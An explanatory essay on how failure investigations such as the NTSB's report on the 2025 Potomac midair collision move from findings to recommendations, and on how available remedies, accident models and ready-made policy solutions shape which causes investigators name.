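# Failure Investigations and Recommendations for Prevention

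## What an investigation finds and what it recommends

An accident investigation is an inquiry into a serious failure, such as an aircraft crash, a death after a medical error, an explosion at a chemical plant or a break-in at a software company. Investigators try to establish what happened and why, and in many fields they also propose changes to prevent a recurrence. They can explain why a valve stuck by examining evidence, but choosing between a better valve and a stricter inspection rule also takes engineering, money and someone's approval. People who study investigations disagree about whether one inquiry should both explain a failure and recommend changes, and about how much investigators' findings about causes depend on the remedies they already know.

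### One case, from evidence to remedy

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet arriving from Wichita collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the collision for a year. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), contains 74 new findings and 50 new recommendations. The board addressed 33 of the recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control. The rest went to the Army, a military policy board on aviation, the Department of Transportation and its inspector general, and RTCA, a body that writes technical standards for aircraft equipment.

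The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, a charted path where the maximum altitude near the airport was 200 feet. The jet's crew had agreed to the controller's request to land on runway 33, and the approach to that runway passes over the route. Investigators reconstructed the rest from flight recorders, radar and tower audio. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but the word "circling", which indicated that the jet was heading for runway 33, did not come through on the helicopter's radio. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight, probably while looking at a different aircraft, and asked to keep clear of it by eye. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, and the crew did not hear the instruction.

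A finding is a statement, supported by evidence, of what happened or why. For example, the NTSB found that a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path to runway 33, and closer if it strayed towards midstream. The NTSB judged this separation insufficient and the risk intolerable. On March 11, 2025, six weeks after the collision and before issuing its final report, it asked the FAA to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from it in the opposite direction.

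That request was a recommendation, which is a proposal to a named body for an action that would prevent a repetition. The remedy is the change itself. Three days later the FAA went further than the proposal and took the stretch off its charts altogether, and the Board closed the recommendation as exceeded. A remedy can also come before any recommendation. According to CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash* (2026), the FAA said on the day the Board adopted its report that it had already cut hourly arrivals at the airport from 36 to 30. One of the new recommendations asked the FAA to reassess that rate.

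A contributing factor is a condition or event that made the failure possible, more likely or worse. The Potomac collision had many, some of them years away from the impact. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff that night to split the work. The helicopter crew was above the route's ceiling and probably did not know it, because permitted errors in the altimeter added up to a reading about 100 feet too low. The FAA could produce no record of the yearly route reviews that its own rules require. Yet its data from January 2018 to February 2025 held 348 encounters in which an airliner or other fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter on the river routes came within 500 feet of each other. (The Board uses the phrase more narrowly: it places the gravest factors under "probable cause" and keeps "contributing" for the others.)

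A safety issue is a continuing weakness that could contribute to future failures, stated without saying how to correct it. The first item on the Board's list, the design of the helicopter routes around the airport, fits this definition well because it leaves open whether to move a route, close it or limit its hours. Other statements already imply a correction. The Board lists a "lack of proactive data sharing", which implies that data should be shared proactively. In one finding, the Board said that regular training in spotting threats and errors would help controllers. That is effectively a recommendation, and the Board later recommended the training.

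A finding also doesn't settle which recommendation should follow. In response to the altimeter error and the associated high flying, the NTSB asked the Army to print the possible size of the error in its helicopter manuals. It also asked the Army to start monitoring recorded flight data, since the Army had not known how routinely its pilots exceeded the ceiling, and asked the FAA to build vertical separation into the design of every route. Someone could accept the finding about the altimeter and still reject all three recommendations.

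Some recommendations address a weakness that did not contribute to the accident. Because of a wrong setting, the helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a system that lets other aircraft and controllers follow it. The Board concluded that this did not contribute, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no ADS-B In, the matching receiver. It still recommended that the armed services let crews switch the broadcast on in flight, because newer collision-avoidance equipment works best when every aircraft transmits. Such a recommendation should be judged by whether it would help prevent future accidents, and evidence from the past accident can support it only indirectly.

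### Why recommendations neither blame nor bind

International aviation rules define a safety recommendation as a proposal by an investigation authority, based on information from an investigation and intended to prevent accidents or incidents. The definition, reproduced in *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), a guide from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), also says that a recommendation "in no case has the purpose of creating presumption of blame or liability".

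One argument for leaving blame out is that blame tends to end the inquiry at the last person who touched the controls. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, argues in a statement printed with the NTSB report that human error in a complex system is a consequence, not a cause. Her example is a train that derailed in Mendon, Missouri, in 2022 after hitting a dump truck on a level crossing. Investigators looked beyond the truck driver and found that the crossing's design hid approaching trains from drivers. The state then dealt with that crossing and 49 others. A more practical argument is that people who expect punishment have good reason to say less, and much of what the Board learned about the Washington tower came from interviews with controllers. An organisation that could lose a lawsuit by accepting a recommendation would also have a reason to refuse it.

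Under this rule, investigators may still say bluntly that an agency failed, but they may not set out to establish who is legally liable. The Board's probable cause opens with the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on earlier warnings, and CNN reported that the Board had "placed blame" on overreliance on pilots' eyesight.

Recommendations also leave the addressee free to refuse. The AAIB states that an addressee has no obligation to act, but must by law reply within 90 days with its plans or its reasons for doing nothing. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, advises investigators against being too prescriptive, because the addressee probably knows better which method would reduce the risk. An investigator who could issue orders would also be, in effect, a second regulator. Regulators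 have to weigh the cost of a rule for every operator, whereas an investigator has studied one accident closely.

The Washington case shows the harm that can follow when the FAA is free to reject recommendations. CBS News reported that after a near miss in 2013, the FAA rejected recommendations to move the helicopter route away from the airport. In November 2024, answering an earlier call from the NTSB for more ADS-B equipment, the FAA wrote that existing requirements were adequate and that it would pursue no more. The collision came about two months later. On February 17, 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent its new recommendations to the FAA's administrator by letter. By late July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed and that Congress had gone into recess without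 passing a final bill.

### Joined, staged and separate arrangements

In a joined arrangement, one body both finds the causes and proposes the remedies, as in the Washington inquiry. In the analysis chapter of its report, the Board concludes that controllers would react faster if alerts showed how severe a conflict was, and in the next sentence it recommends improving the alerts.

A staged arrangement keeps findings and recommendations in one inquiry but handles them in separate steps. The sequence in ICAO's manual can be used this way. Investigators list the events that led to the accident, pick out those that matter for safety and look for the factors underlying them. They then judge how much risk each factor carries and how good the existing defences are. They draw up options, and compare their benefits, cost and feasibility, only if a factor is risky and poorly defended. ICAO still expects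 findings and recommendations to appear in the same final report, so keeping the steps separate depends on the investigators' discipline.

Investigating a failure and recommending changes can be assigned to different bodies. A body that does both can still leave part of the decision to others, as the NTSB did with the tower's radio frequencies. Helicopters and airliners spoke to the same controller on different frequencies, so the two crews could not hear each other, and the Board found that this reduced pilots' awareness of the traffic. A shared frequency would let crews hear each other, but it would also raise the chance of two people transmitting at once and blocking each other, as had happened seconds before the collision. The Board therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the change with local operators before deciding.

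The main reason for having one body both investigate and recommend is that the people who know a failure best are well placed to say what would have prevented it. By the end of the Washington inquiry, the public docket ran to more than 19,000 pages, which no newcomer could absorb quickly. Close knowledge also helps rule out remedies that only sound right. The investigators could show that the midair collision would have happened even if the helicopter had been broadcasting its position, while an outsider might well have made the missing broadcast the centre of the response. Combining the two jobs also saves time. The Board issued its urgent recommendation on Route 4 as soon as it understood the 75-foot gap, without waiting for a second body to study the evidence.

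The main reason for separating findings from recommendations is that having a remedy in mind can bias the investigation. Investigators who already have one may collect the evidence that bears on it, and may use it as their stop rule, the usually unstated criterion for tracing causes no further back. Homendy quotes a former FAA official who learned from NTSB investigators that the root cause is whatever "you have to change" to prevent a repetition. On that definition, nobody can name the cause without first having a remedy. The Board has asked for collision-avoidance equipment in all civil aircraft since 1969, and after the Washington accident it simulated how such equipment would have performed. It may have chosen those tests because half a century of similar accidents had taught it where to look, or because it already favoured the remedy. The report does not settle which, but two of its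 findings count against a serious distortion. The Board found that the missing ADS-B Out broadcast played no part in the accident, though this did not help its own campaign, and it listed the route's location first in the probable cause, ranking the limits of the alerting equipment lower.

### Methods of inquiry and available remedies

Investigators' methods of inquiry limit what they can find. The available remedies also limit what they propose, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

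The Washington case shows how a missing method can limit an investigation. Federal rules call for alcohol tests within two hours of such an accident where possible, and drug tests within four. The FAA took almost three and a half hours to decide that the controllers needed testing, and by then they had gone home. It tested them for drugs the following day and never tested them for alcohol. The NTSB could report only that it had no evidence of impairment and that the missing tests had substantially limited the evidence. Investigators did have the helicopter's voice recorder, and without it nobody could have known that the word "circling" had dropped out.

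An investigation's methods also include its accident model, the set of assumptions about how accidents happen that guides where investigators look. Homendy cites the psychologist James Reason for the view that several barriers must fail before a single error leads to an accident in a well-defended system. Investigators who start from this view will look for failed barriers in the tower, the Army and the FAA, so a report with 74 findings spread across all three is roughly what one would expect. The findings may still be correct, but their number and spread are not independent evidence for the model.

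The remedies available also influence what investigators recommend. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned the crew of traffic but could not tell them how to manoeuvre, because it suppresses such instructions below 900 feet during descent. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet, cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent, and a version for helicopters cut it by more than half. The helicopter version was not yet on sale, so the Board asked RTCA to finish the technical standard and the FAA to require the equipment afterwards. Investigators can therefore propose a remedy that is not yet on sale, but it helps a great deal if someone has already designed it and they can test it in a simulator.

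When a risky practice has no good substitute, a recommendation can be much weaker than the finding behind it. The Board concluded that relying on pilots to keep apart by eye had introduced "unacceptable risk" into the airspace around the airport. It recommended route designs that keep helicopters vertically clear of arriving and departing aircraft, better alerting equipment, and controller training on the limits of eyesight, but it did not recommend ending the practice. This is probably because, as its analysis explains earlier, applying standard radar spacing at all times would force controllers to hold helicopters and repeatedly send airliners around, adding to the workload and congestion that the Board was also worried about.

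## How the cures at hand influence which causes are found

The Washington investigators recorded one risk they had no good way to remove, the reliance on pilots' eyesight. But Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued in 1990 that investigators often trace causes back only until they reach one they know how to correct. If he was right, the causes in a report partly reflect the remedies its writers already knew. This isn't clearly a fault, because people who want to prevent accidents have good reason to look for things they can change.

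### Where investigators stop tracing causes

Six years earlier, in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* (1984), Rasmussen and the French psychologist Jacques Leplat had used a road accident to show how investigators work backwards. A driver's usual lorry had broken down, so he took a replacement, which had faulty brakes, and set off with too heavy a load. Road repairs had closed his normal route, and the detour turned out to include a steep slope. He lost control on the way down, hit a wall and was severely injured.

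An investigator who traces the faulty brakes to poor maintenance could go on to ask why the maintenance was poor, who set the workshop's budget and why the owners thought it was enough. Each answer would raise another question, and the logic of cause and effect doesn't determine where to stop.

Rasmussen's *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) addresses this problem, starting with how an accident is described before anyone traces its causes. Anyone describing an accident has to divide a continuous flow of change into separate, named events. For example, "the driver lost control" covers many things that happened to wheels, brakes and hands within a few seconds. Readers accept such a phrase if it matches their own experience and otherwise ask for more detail, so how finely the investigator has to divide the events depends on the audience.

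The investigator then works back from one event to the next. Rasmussen gives three reasons for stopping. The information may run out. If a garage kept no record of its brake inspections, for example, nobody can find out who missed the fault. The investigator may also reach an event that is abnormal but familiar, such as a driver misjudging a hill, and accept it as the explanation. Or the investigator may reach a cause with an available remedy, which Rasmussen calls a "cure". If the firm can buy a warning light for worn brakes, the investigator can accept worn brakes as the cause.

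What seems familiar and curable depends on a person's job. An operator, a supervisor, a designer and a judge may therefore study the same accident and stop at different points, even if none of them reasons incorrectly. Leplat and Rasmussen had already noticed a small version of this in 1984. When a failed part is easy to replace, they wrote, investigators typically take it as the cause and look into its design or manufacture only in special circumstances.

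Rasmussen then asked what the investigation is for. Someone who wants to explain an accident can stop once the account makes sense to its audience. Someone who wants to assign blame has to find a person who did the wrong thing while in control of their actions. That search tends to lead to people close to the accident, such as the lorry driver, because a distant manager's influence passes through many other people's decisions. Someone who wants to improve safety has to find a point where a change would work, whether or not anyone did anything wrong there. For example, a lorry with no overload alarm may meet every rule, but an alarm might still have prevented the crash.

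Problems arise when investigators use one of these rules to decide when to stop, then use the result for a different purpose. "The driver misjudged the slope" may be a satisfying explanation, and perhaps a fair verdict, but it gives the firm little to change. Rasmussen reached this conclusion by reasoning about how people explain events. He did not count how often real investigators stop because they have found a cure, so his argument shows that a bias is possible but not how large it is.

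This also makes "root cause" a less definite term than it sounds. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin tried to define it for an international engineering standard. His *Root Cause Analysis* (2012) defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor that has no causal predecessor once the investigator applies a stopping rule. With a different rule, the same accident has a different root cause. Ladkin accepted this, but he required the rule to be "reasoned and explicit" so that a reader could see why the tracing ended and disagree with it. By early 2013, he expected that the standards body would not use his text.

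### How accident models select causes

Accident models, like remedies, can steer an investigator. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that these models influence both the data that investigators collect and the factors that they call causes. She was mainly criticising models that treat an accident as a chain of events. In such a model, an investigator can always add an earlier event, so the choice of a first event is arbitrary. Choosing the links between events also takes judgement.

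Her example is an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to fly the approach named after the Rozo radio beacon. He later typed R into the flight management system, the computer that helps pilots navigate, when he should have typed ROZO. This selected a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains.

Nobody disputes those two events, but Leveson lists seven explanations for how the first led to the second. Two concern the crew. The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot, and the pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path. The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, although the computer needed the full name. The computer didn't warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline had not trained its pilots properly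 on duplicate identifiers. The company that supplied the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines that the two differed. No worldwide standard governed how suppliers should build navigation databases.

According to Leveson, each of these explanations is logically complete, so the choice of one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. Each also points to a different remedy, which a different group would have to carry out. An airline's training department can deal with the training gap, for example, but it can't write a worldwide database standard. If that department investigated alone and concluded that the pilots needed training, an outsider couldn't tell from the conclusion whether the department reached it because of the evidence or because training was the remedy it could provide.

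An accident model can produce the same match between cause and remedy even when nobody has a remedy in mind beforehand. Leveson points out that event-chain models mostly contain failed components, and that engineers who think in those terms respond by strengthening components or adding spares that take over after a failure. This works well for mechanical parts, but it can go wrong with software. NASA tested an experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software and a system to manage them in case one contained an error. All the software problems in the flight tests came from the managing system, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

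So a report in which every cause has a convenient remedy is weak evidence that the remedies came first, because the accident model may have led investigators to both. Leveson's case studies can't separate the two influences, since that would require varying the available remedies while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse. She was also proposing her own model, and chose cases that showed the weaknesses of its rivals. Researchers later compared eight investigation manuals, looking for accident models in the instructions to investigators.

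Leveson's discussion of Bhopal raises a different worry, that an easy remedy may do little to prevent an accident. In December 1984 a maintenance worker at Union Carbide's plant there left out a slip disk that should have been in place while workers washed out some pipes, and a catastrophic leak followed. Over the preceding years the company and its Indian subsidiary had removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce. She argues that some other event would have set off the disaster if the disk had been in place. Rasmussen, whom she quotes, made the same point about accidents in general in 1997, writing that if one trigger is blocked, another will probably set off the accident later. If Leveson is right, a rule about slip disks would have been easy to adopt but would have done almost nothing to prevent the disaster. Her claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun the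 plant's history, but a similar, far less damaging leak the year before gives it some support.

Leveson would have investigators identify all seven factors in the Cali accident. That would correct for too narrow a choice of cause, but each factor has causes of its own. With a wider model, investigators trace causes further back, but they still have to justify where they stop.

### Causes as things people can change

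The philosopher R. G. Collingwood would have questioned whether stopping an investigation at a cause with a known cure distorts anything. *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (Collingwood, 2014), first published in 1938, distinguishes three senses of "cause". In the oldest, one person causes another to act by giving him a motive. The second is used in theoretical science, where Collingwood preferred to speak of laws and their instances. In the third, used in practical work such as medicine and engineering, a cause is something people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. Collingwood thought it would be clearer to call cause and effect in this sense means and ends.

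Collingwood's *Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) applies the practical sense of "cause" to a car that skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is that he took the corner too fast. For the county surveyor it is the surface or slope of the road, and for the manufacturer it is the design of the car. Collingwood accepted all three answers, because in the practical sense the cause for each person is the condition that person can control. On this view, an investigator who stops at a cause with a cure has correctly identified a cause.

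Collingwood wrote that doctors would denounce a medical researcher's claim to have found the cause of a disease as a sham if the discovery gave them no way to treat or prevent the disease. But doctors have accepted causes before they had effective treatments. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) points out that doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart and artery disease long before statins gave them an effective treatment. The inherited variants of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 that raise the risk of cancer are causes that nobody can yet alter. Medical research often aims to bring a known cause under control, which would be strange if only controllable things could be causes.

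Vandenbroucke and colleagues were arguing with other epidemiologists, who wanted their field to study only causes that correspond to something people could feasibly do. One defender of this restriction, Miguel Hernán, asks what use it is to estimate an effect that policy makers cannot translate into an intervention. The claim "Poor maintenance caused the lorry crash" is vague in the way he objects to, because nobody can predict what better maintenance would achieve until someone specifies whether the workshop would inspect brakes every month or replace them every year. Thinking about remedies early can therefore make a causal claim more exact, but it becomes harmful when investigators discard a claim because they can't yet attach a remedy to it.

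Later philosophers kept the link between causes and change but dropped the requirement that a person could make the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this version, which James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An intervention is a "surgical" change to a factor, one that can affect the outcome only through that factor. A factor is a cause if the outcome would change under some such intervention, whether or not anybody could carry it out. The moon's gravity causes the tides on this definition, though nobody can move the moon. Woodward's account thus supports the idea that changing a cause is a way to change its effect, but gives no reason to count only the factors people can change.

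A remedy may work without revealing the cause of the problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of patients who are given an ineffective drug and recover through the placebo effect. Similarly, if accidents fall after a firm retrains its staff, the reason may be that supervisors watched the work more closely during the training period. The firm would then be wrong to conclude that lack of knowledge had caused the earlier accidents.

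Leplat and Rasmussen proposed that people who analyse work accidents should look for possible improvements instead of past causes. The analyst first draws a tree of variations, which are departures from the normal working day. In the lorry case these include the closed road, the replacement vehicle and the overload. Each arrow in the tree means that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. Where several events had to coincide, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident.

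The analyst then goes through the whole tree and asks at each point what could cancel the variation, or break the path from one variation to the next. For the overload, Leplat and Rasmussen suggest an alarm or an easy way to check the lorry's weight, and changes to company policy and pay, which influence how much drivers carry. For the faulty brakes, they suggest regular inspections or a device that detects wear. New rules could govern which lorry a driver receives when his own breaks down. Even at the moment of the crash, practical training in emergencies might have helped the driver handle the lorry better, and a seat belt might have spared him injury.

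They also argue that some obvious remedies fail because skilled people do much of their work by habit, without reasoning it through. A sign or lecture about how load and slope interact will therefore probably not help an experienced driver, who doesn't calculate this on the road. The remedy has to reach someone who thinks consciously about the decision, such as the person who plans the routes or designs the lorry.

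The method also leaves out some causes. Leplat and Rasmussen set aside the three points in the tree that concern the road, because these "do not lend themselves to control in the present context", and they call a gentler slope an ad hoc solution of little general use. A haulage company would probably agree, but a road authority investigating the same crash would have put the slope near the top of its list, much as Collingwood's surveyor did. The search for improvements was meant to replace the search for causes, but it also depends on who is searching.

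Leplat and Rasmussen recognized that it is all too easy to think of changes that would have prevented one particular accident. To guard against this, they overlay the trees from many similar accidents and keep the changes that would have worked repeatedly. This requires people who know how the job is normally done and a large set of uniform reports, which only a central safety authority is likely to have. They reported encouraging test cases but said the method needed further development before anyone could judge its practical value.

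Ladkin objects to including remedies in the definition of root cause analysis. The official electrotechnical vocabulary defines it as a process that identifies the cause of a failure "so it can be removed". He replies that nobody can remove something that has already happened, such as a car entering a bend too fast. This objection is partly about wording, since the definition presumably refers to removing similar conditions in future. His stronger objection is that some investigations exist to establish responsibility, and a definition that mentions only removal would leave them out.

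### When stopping at a remedy is a mistake

To prevent failures, it makes sense to look for causes that people can change. In Leplat and Rasmussen's method, the analyst lists possible changes across the whole tree before choosing among them. Under the stop rule that Rasmussen described in 1990, by contrast, the investigator stops as soon as a cure is available and so takes the first one found. That cure is often the most familiar or the cheapest, and it may also be one of the weakest.

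Favoring causes that already have a cure can lead to more accidents, as an invented example shows. Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of recurring each year. Retraining the operators, which the firm can do now, would cut the risk to 9%. Redesigning the equipment would cut it to 3%, but nobody has developed the redesign yet. Adding the yearly risks gives the expected number of repeats. Over five years, retraining alone gives 5 × 0.09, or 0.45. Doing nothing for two years and then installing the redesign gives 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.03, or 0.29.

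| Response | Yearly risk, years 1–2 | Yearly risk, years 3–5 | Expected repeats over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Retraining alone | 9% | 9% | 0.45 |
| Redesign alone, after two years | 10% | 3% | 0.29 |
| Retraining now, redesign after two years | 9% | 3% | 0.27 |

Even a late redesign can prevent more repeats than retraining alone. If it takes *t* years, the expected number of repeats is 0.10*t* + 0.03(5 − *t*), which stays below the 0.45 expected from retraining alone as long as *t* is less than about 4.3 years. The redesign can also be uncertain. If the engineers will either deliver it after two years or never deliver it, waiting for them still leads to fewer expected repeats than retraining alone when their chance of success is above roughly 24%.

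In practice the firm rarely has to choose between the two. It can retrain its operators at once while the engineers keep investigating, and the last row of the table shows that this gives the fewest expected repeats. The calculation assumes that the redesign brings the risk down to 3% with or without the training. Having retraining available is a good reason to start it, but not to end the investigation. If the firm closes the case after the training, it can expect 0.45 repeats instead of 0.27.

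Acting early can also do harm by delaying the better remedy. The same people may have to organise the training and work on the redesign, or managers may feel less urgency once they have done something. With these numbers, retraining first is worthwhile only if it delays the redesign by less than about four months. Real investigators don't have such exact figures, and their estimates for a redesign that does not exist are likely to be much less reliable than those for a training course they have run before. The example also ignores cost, and a very expensive redesign might be the wrong choice even if it prevented more accidents.

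A better stop rule for prevention would therefore compare remedies. Investigators could reasonably stop when further tracing is unlikely to reveal a change worth the extra search. They would still have to guess, but they could write down their guess, as Ladkin's definition requires, so that others could challenge it. They could also record a cause with no known remedy as a safety issue, so that engineers know what to work on. Investigators can act early and still keep searching, as the NTSB did after its urgent request about Route 4.

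### Ready-made solutions in policy making

Policy makers who respond to a failure are usually further from the evidence than investigators are, and many already have proposals they support. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called the underlying habit the law of the instrument and wrote that a small boy with a hammer will discover that everything needs hammering. Kaplan was writing about scientists, who tend to frame problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. His "law" is an informal observation without measurements behind it, but it applies easily to a regulator who mostly writes rules or a company that sells monitoring software.

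Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen developed the idea further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They described organisations with unclear goals and shifting membership, and universities were their main example. In their model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice are four fairly independent streams, whereas in the textbook picture people define a problem, search for solutions and choose the best. The model treats a meeting or a budget round as a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them. Which solution gets paired with which problem depends a good deal on what is in the bin at the same time.

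In this model, a solution is somebody's product, and it can exist before anyone has the problem it will later solve. For example, supporters of the computer were looking for questions it could answer. According to the model, people in organisations often don't know the question until they know the answer, which is close to saying that the remedy defines the cause.

Cohen, March and Olsen also built a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers. In most of the conditions they simulated, decision makers more often made a choice before any problem had become attached to it, or after its problems had moved to another choice, than by solving the attached problems. This supports the claim that organisations can make decisions without solving problems. It gives little support to the claim that people start with a solution and look for a problem it fits, because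 the program represented solutions by a single fixed number, which set how effectively people's effort turned into decisions.

John Kingdon adapted the model to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people working in and around health and transport policy. Problems come to officials' attention through statistics, disasters and complaints. Specialists discuss and revise proposals, sometimes for years, and the political mood changes independently. A major change becomes likely when these briefly come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and connect it to a problem when the window opens.

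Supporters of urban public transport presented much the same proposal first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and after the oil shortages of the 1970s to the need to save energy. The proposal came before the latest problem, so that problem did not produce it. But trains and buses may help with all three problems, so a change of justification doesn't show that a proposal is bad, even if it looks opportunistic.

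Networks of people, as well as individual entrepreneurs, can promote a remedy. In *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016), Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett call these networks "instrument constituencies", a term they took from Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons. Members may include academics, consultants, officials and companies who share an interest in a particular policy tool. Voß and Simons had studied emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The people who designed, studied and ran these markets built careers and expertise that depended on the tool, so they had reasons to promote it for new pollutants and in new countries. Members may sincerely believe in the tool, and they usually know more about it than anyone else. After a failure, they will often be the first to offer a detailed plan, when nobody has prepared a comparable one for the alternatives.

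A disaster is a good test of these theories because it opens a policy window on a known date. Thomas Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examines several kinds of disaster, including those that affected aviation security. In July 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Many people suspected a bomb. That September a commission under Vice President Al Gore proposed better detection of explosives and other security measures, and Congress acted on security the following month. In 2000 the NTSB concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. The government had therefore adopted measures against bombs in response to an accident that a bomb had not caused. Many of the ideas were older than the crash, since the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 had already prompted debate about baggage and explosives.

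Birkland distinguishes between officials, who may learn that a tool works badly and replace it, and advocates, who may learn how to use an event to argue for what they already wanted. From outside, the two can look alike. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argued that many reports on the lessons of a disaster appear too quickly to contain much learning, and mainly show that somebody in authority has responded. A new law passed after a disaster is not enough to show that learning took place. That would require evidence that people understood the event differently afterwards, and that the new understanding led to the change in policy.

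There are good arguments for ready-made remedies, however. A proposal that has circulated for years has usually met more criticism than one invented last week. In Kingdon's account, specialists drop many ideas because they are impractical or too expensive, so those that survive have at least been screened for these faults. Another industry or country may have already tried the remedy. Designing the perfect response also takes time, during which an accident can recur and public attention may fade. The old remedy may also be right, in which case one would expect it to come up after each similar accident, and its supporters would be justified in repeating it.

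The age of a proposal is therefore a poor guide to its quality. A better test is whether the remedy would have prevented the failure and, if not, which other failures it would prevent and how likely those are. The measures that followed TWA Flight 800 would not have prevented that crash, but they may be justified by the risk of bombings, since terrorists had destroyed airliners that way before and could do so again. Supporters could have made that case without waiting for the NTSB's findings. The same test applies to the AI policy proposals of 2026, and supporters of any remedy should be able to say which finding would lead them to withdraw it.

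## Experiments on proposing solutions before the problem is understood

Rasmussen had no measurements of how often investigators stop at a cause they can fix, but psychologists can measure something similar in a laboratory. They give some participants a solution, habit or instruction, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups. Most participants have been students working on puzzles or design tasks, and only a few studies have used professional accident investigators.

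### Maier's discussion groups

Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, studied how small groups solve problems, many of them about work. In a 1960 experiment, he and L. R. Hoffman asked groups with untrained leaders to agree on a solution, and then on another. Maier later reported in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967) that the second solution tended to be better than the first. He thought this was because an untrained leader tends to dominate the first discussion but leaves the others freer to talk once he has won his point.

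Other explanations fit equally well. By the second round, a group has spent longer on the problem and has already used up its most obvious answer. Maier's review mentions no comparison groups that spent the same time on a single solution, and it doesn't give the size of the improvement. Whatever the reason, proposing a solution early did not stop these groups from finding a better one when someone made them continue, so the result is better evidence against stopping at the first solution than against proposing it.

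Groups left to themselves often stop looking for better solutions once they favour one. Hoffman and Maier studied leaderless groups of three or four people in 1964 and scored each proposed solution by subtracting the critical comments from the favourable ones. Groups adopted the first solution to reach a score of 15 about 85% of the time, whatever its quality, and better solutions that came up afterwards had little chance of serious consideration. Because the score counts comments rather than supporters, a solution with 20 favourable comments and 5 critical ones reaches 15 even if one person made most of the 20. The finding suggests that groups can settle on an answer without comparing it with the best one available. It doesn't prove that early praise causes a group to adopt a solution, because people who have already made up their minds will speak well of their choice.

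Maier's experiment with Allen Solem, *Improving Solutions by Turning Choice Situations into Problems* (1962), bears more directly on remedies. In a choice, people pick from options already listed, while in a problem they can look for new ones. Maier's review gives an example from the telephone industry. A supervisor with one new truck for his crew would try to work out which driver deserved it, and the others would complain that he was unfair. Crews that made the decision themselves always settled on a general exchange of trucks, which left several drivers better off. The supervisors never thought of this, perhaps because they had begun by asking who should get the new truck.

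According to Maier, solutions are better and more acceptable to the group when the leader delays "solution-mindedness" and takes up the different aspects of the problem separately. He cites the 1962 experiment and two of his own books for this. But a leader who does this both holds back solutions and keeps everyone talking about the same aspect of the problem at the same time. Maier credits this kind of orderly discussion with improving solutions in other experiments, so it is hard to know how much the delay adds.

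The same review gives some support to joined arrangements. Maier argued that people who help make a decision understand it better, because they know which alternatives the group considered and why it discarded them. If one body hands its findings to another, the second has to recover that knowledge from a report. He also argued that people are more willing to carry out a decision they took part in, and that a mediocre solution they accept can work better than a good one they don't. Acceptance matters for recommendations because the organisations that receive them can usually refuse them.

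### How the advice to wait spread

The psychologist Robyn Dawes's textbook *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988) presented Maier's work as a rule that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone suggests a solution. To show that the rule works, Dawes described one of Maier's experiments, in which participants play three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers differ in ability but rotate among three jobs, mainly because the ablest and most dominant of them wants to avoid boredom. An efficiency expert calculates that productivity would rise by 20% if each worker instead kept the job that suited his ability, and the participants discuss the expert's advice.

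Groups without the rule immediately start arguing about whether productivity matters more than autonomy and relief from boredom. Groups with the rule are much more likely to find another arrangement, in which the two abler workers rotate and the least able stays on the easiest job. This arrangement raises productivity by 19%, which keeps nearly all of the gain, and still gives two of the workers some variety. All the groups had heard the expert's remedy before they began, so the experiment suggests that people who already know of one remedy can still consider others if they have to discuss the problem first.

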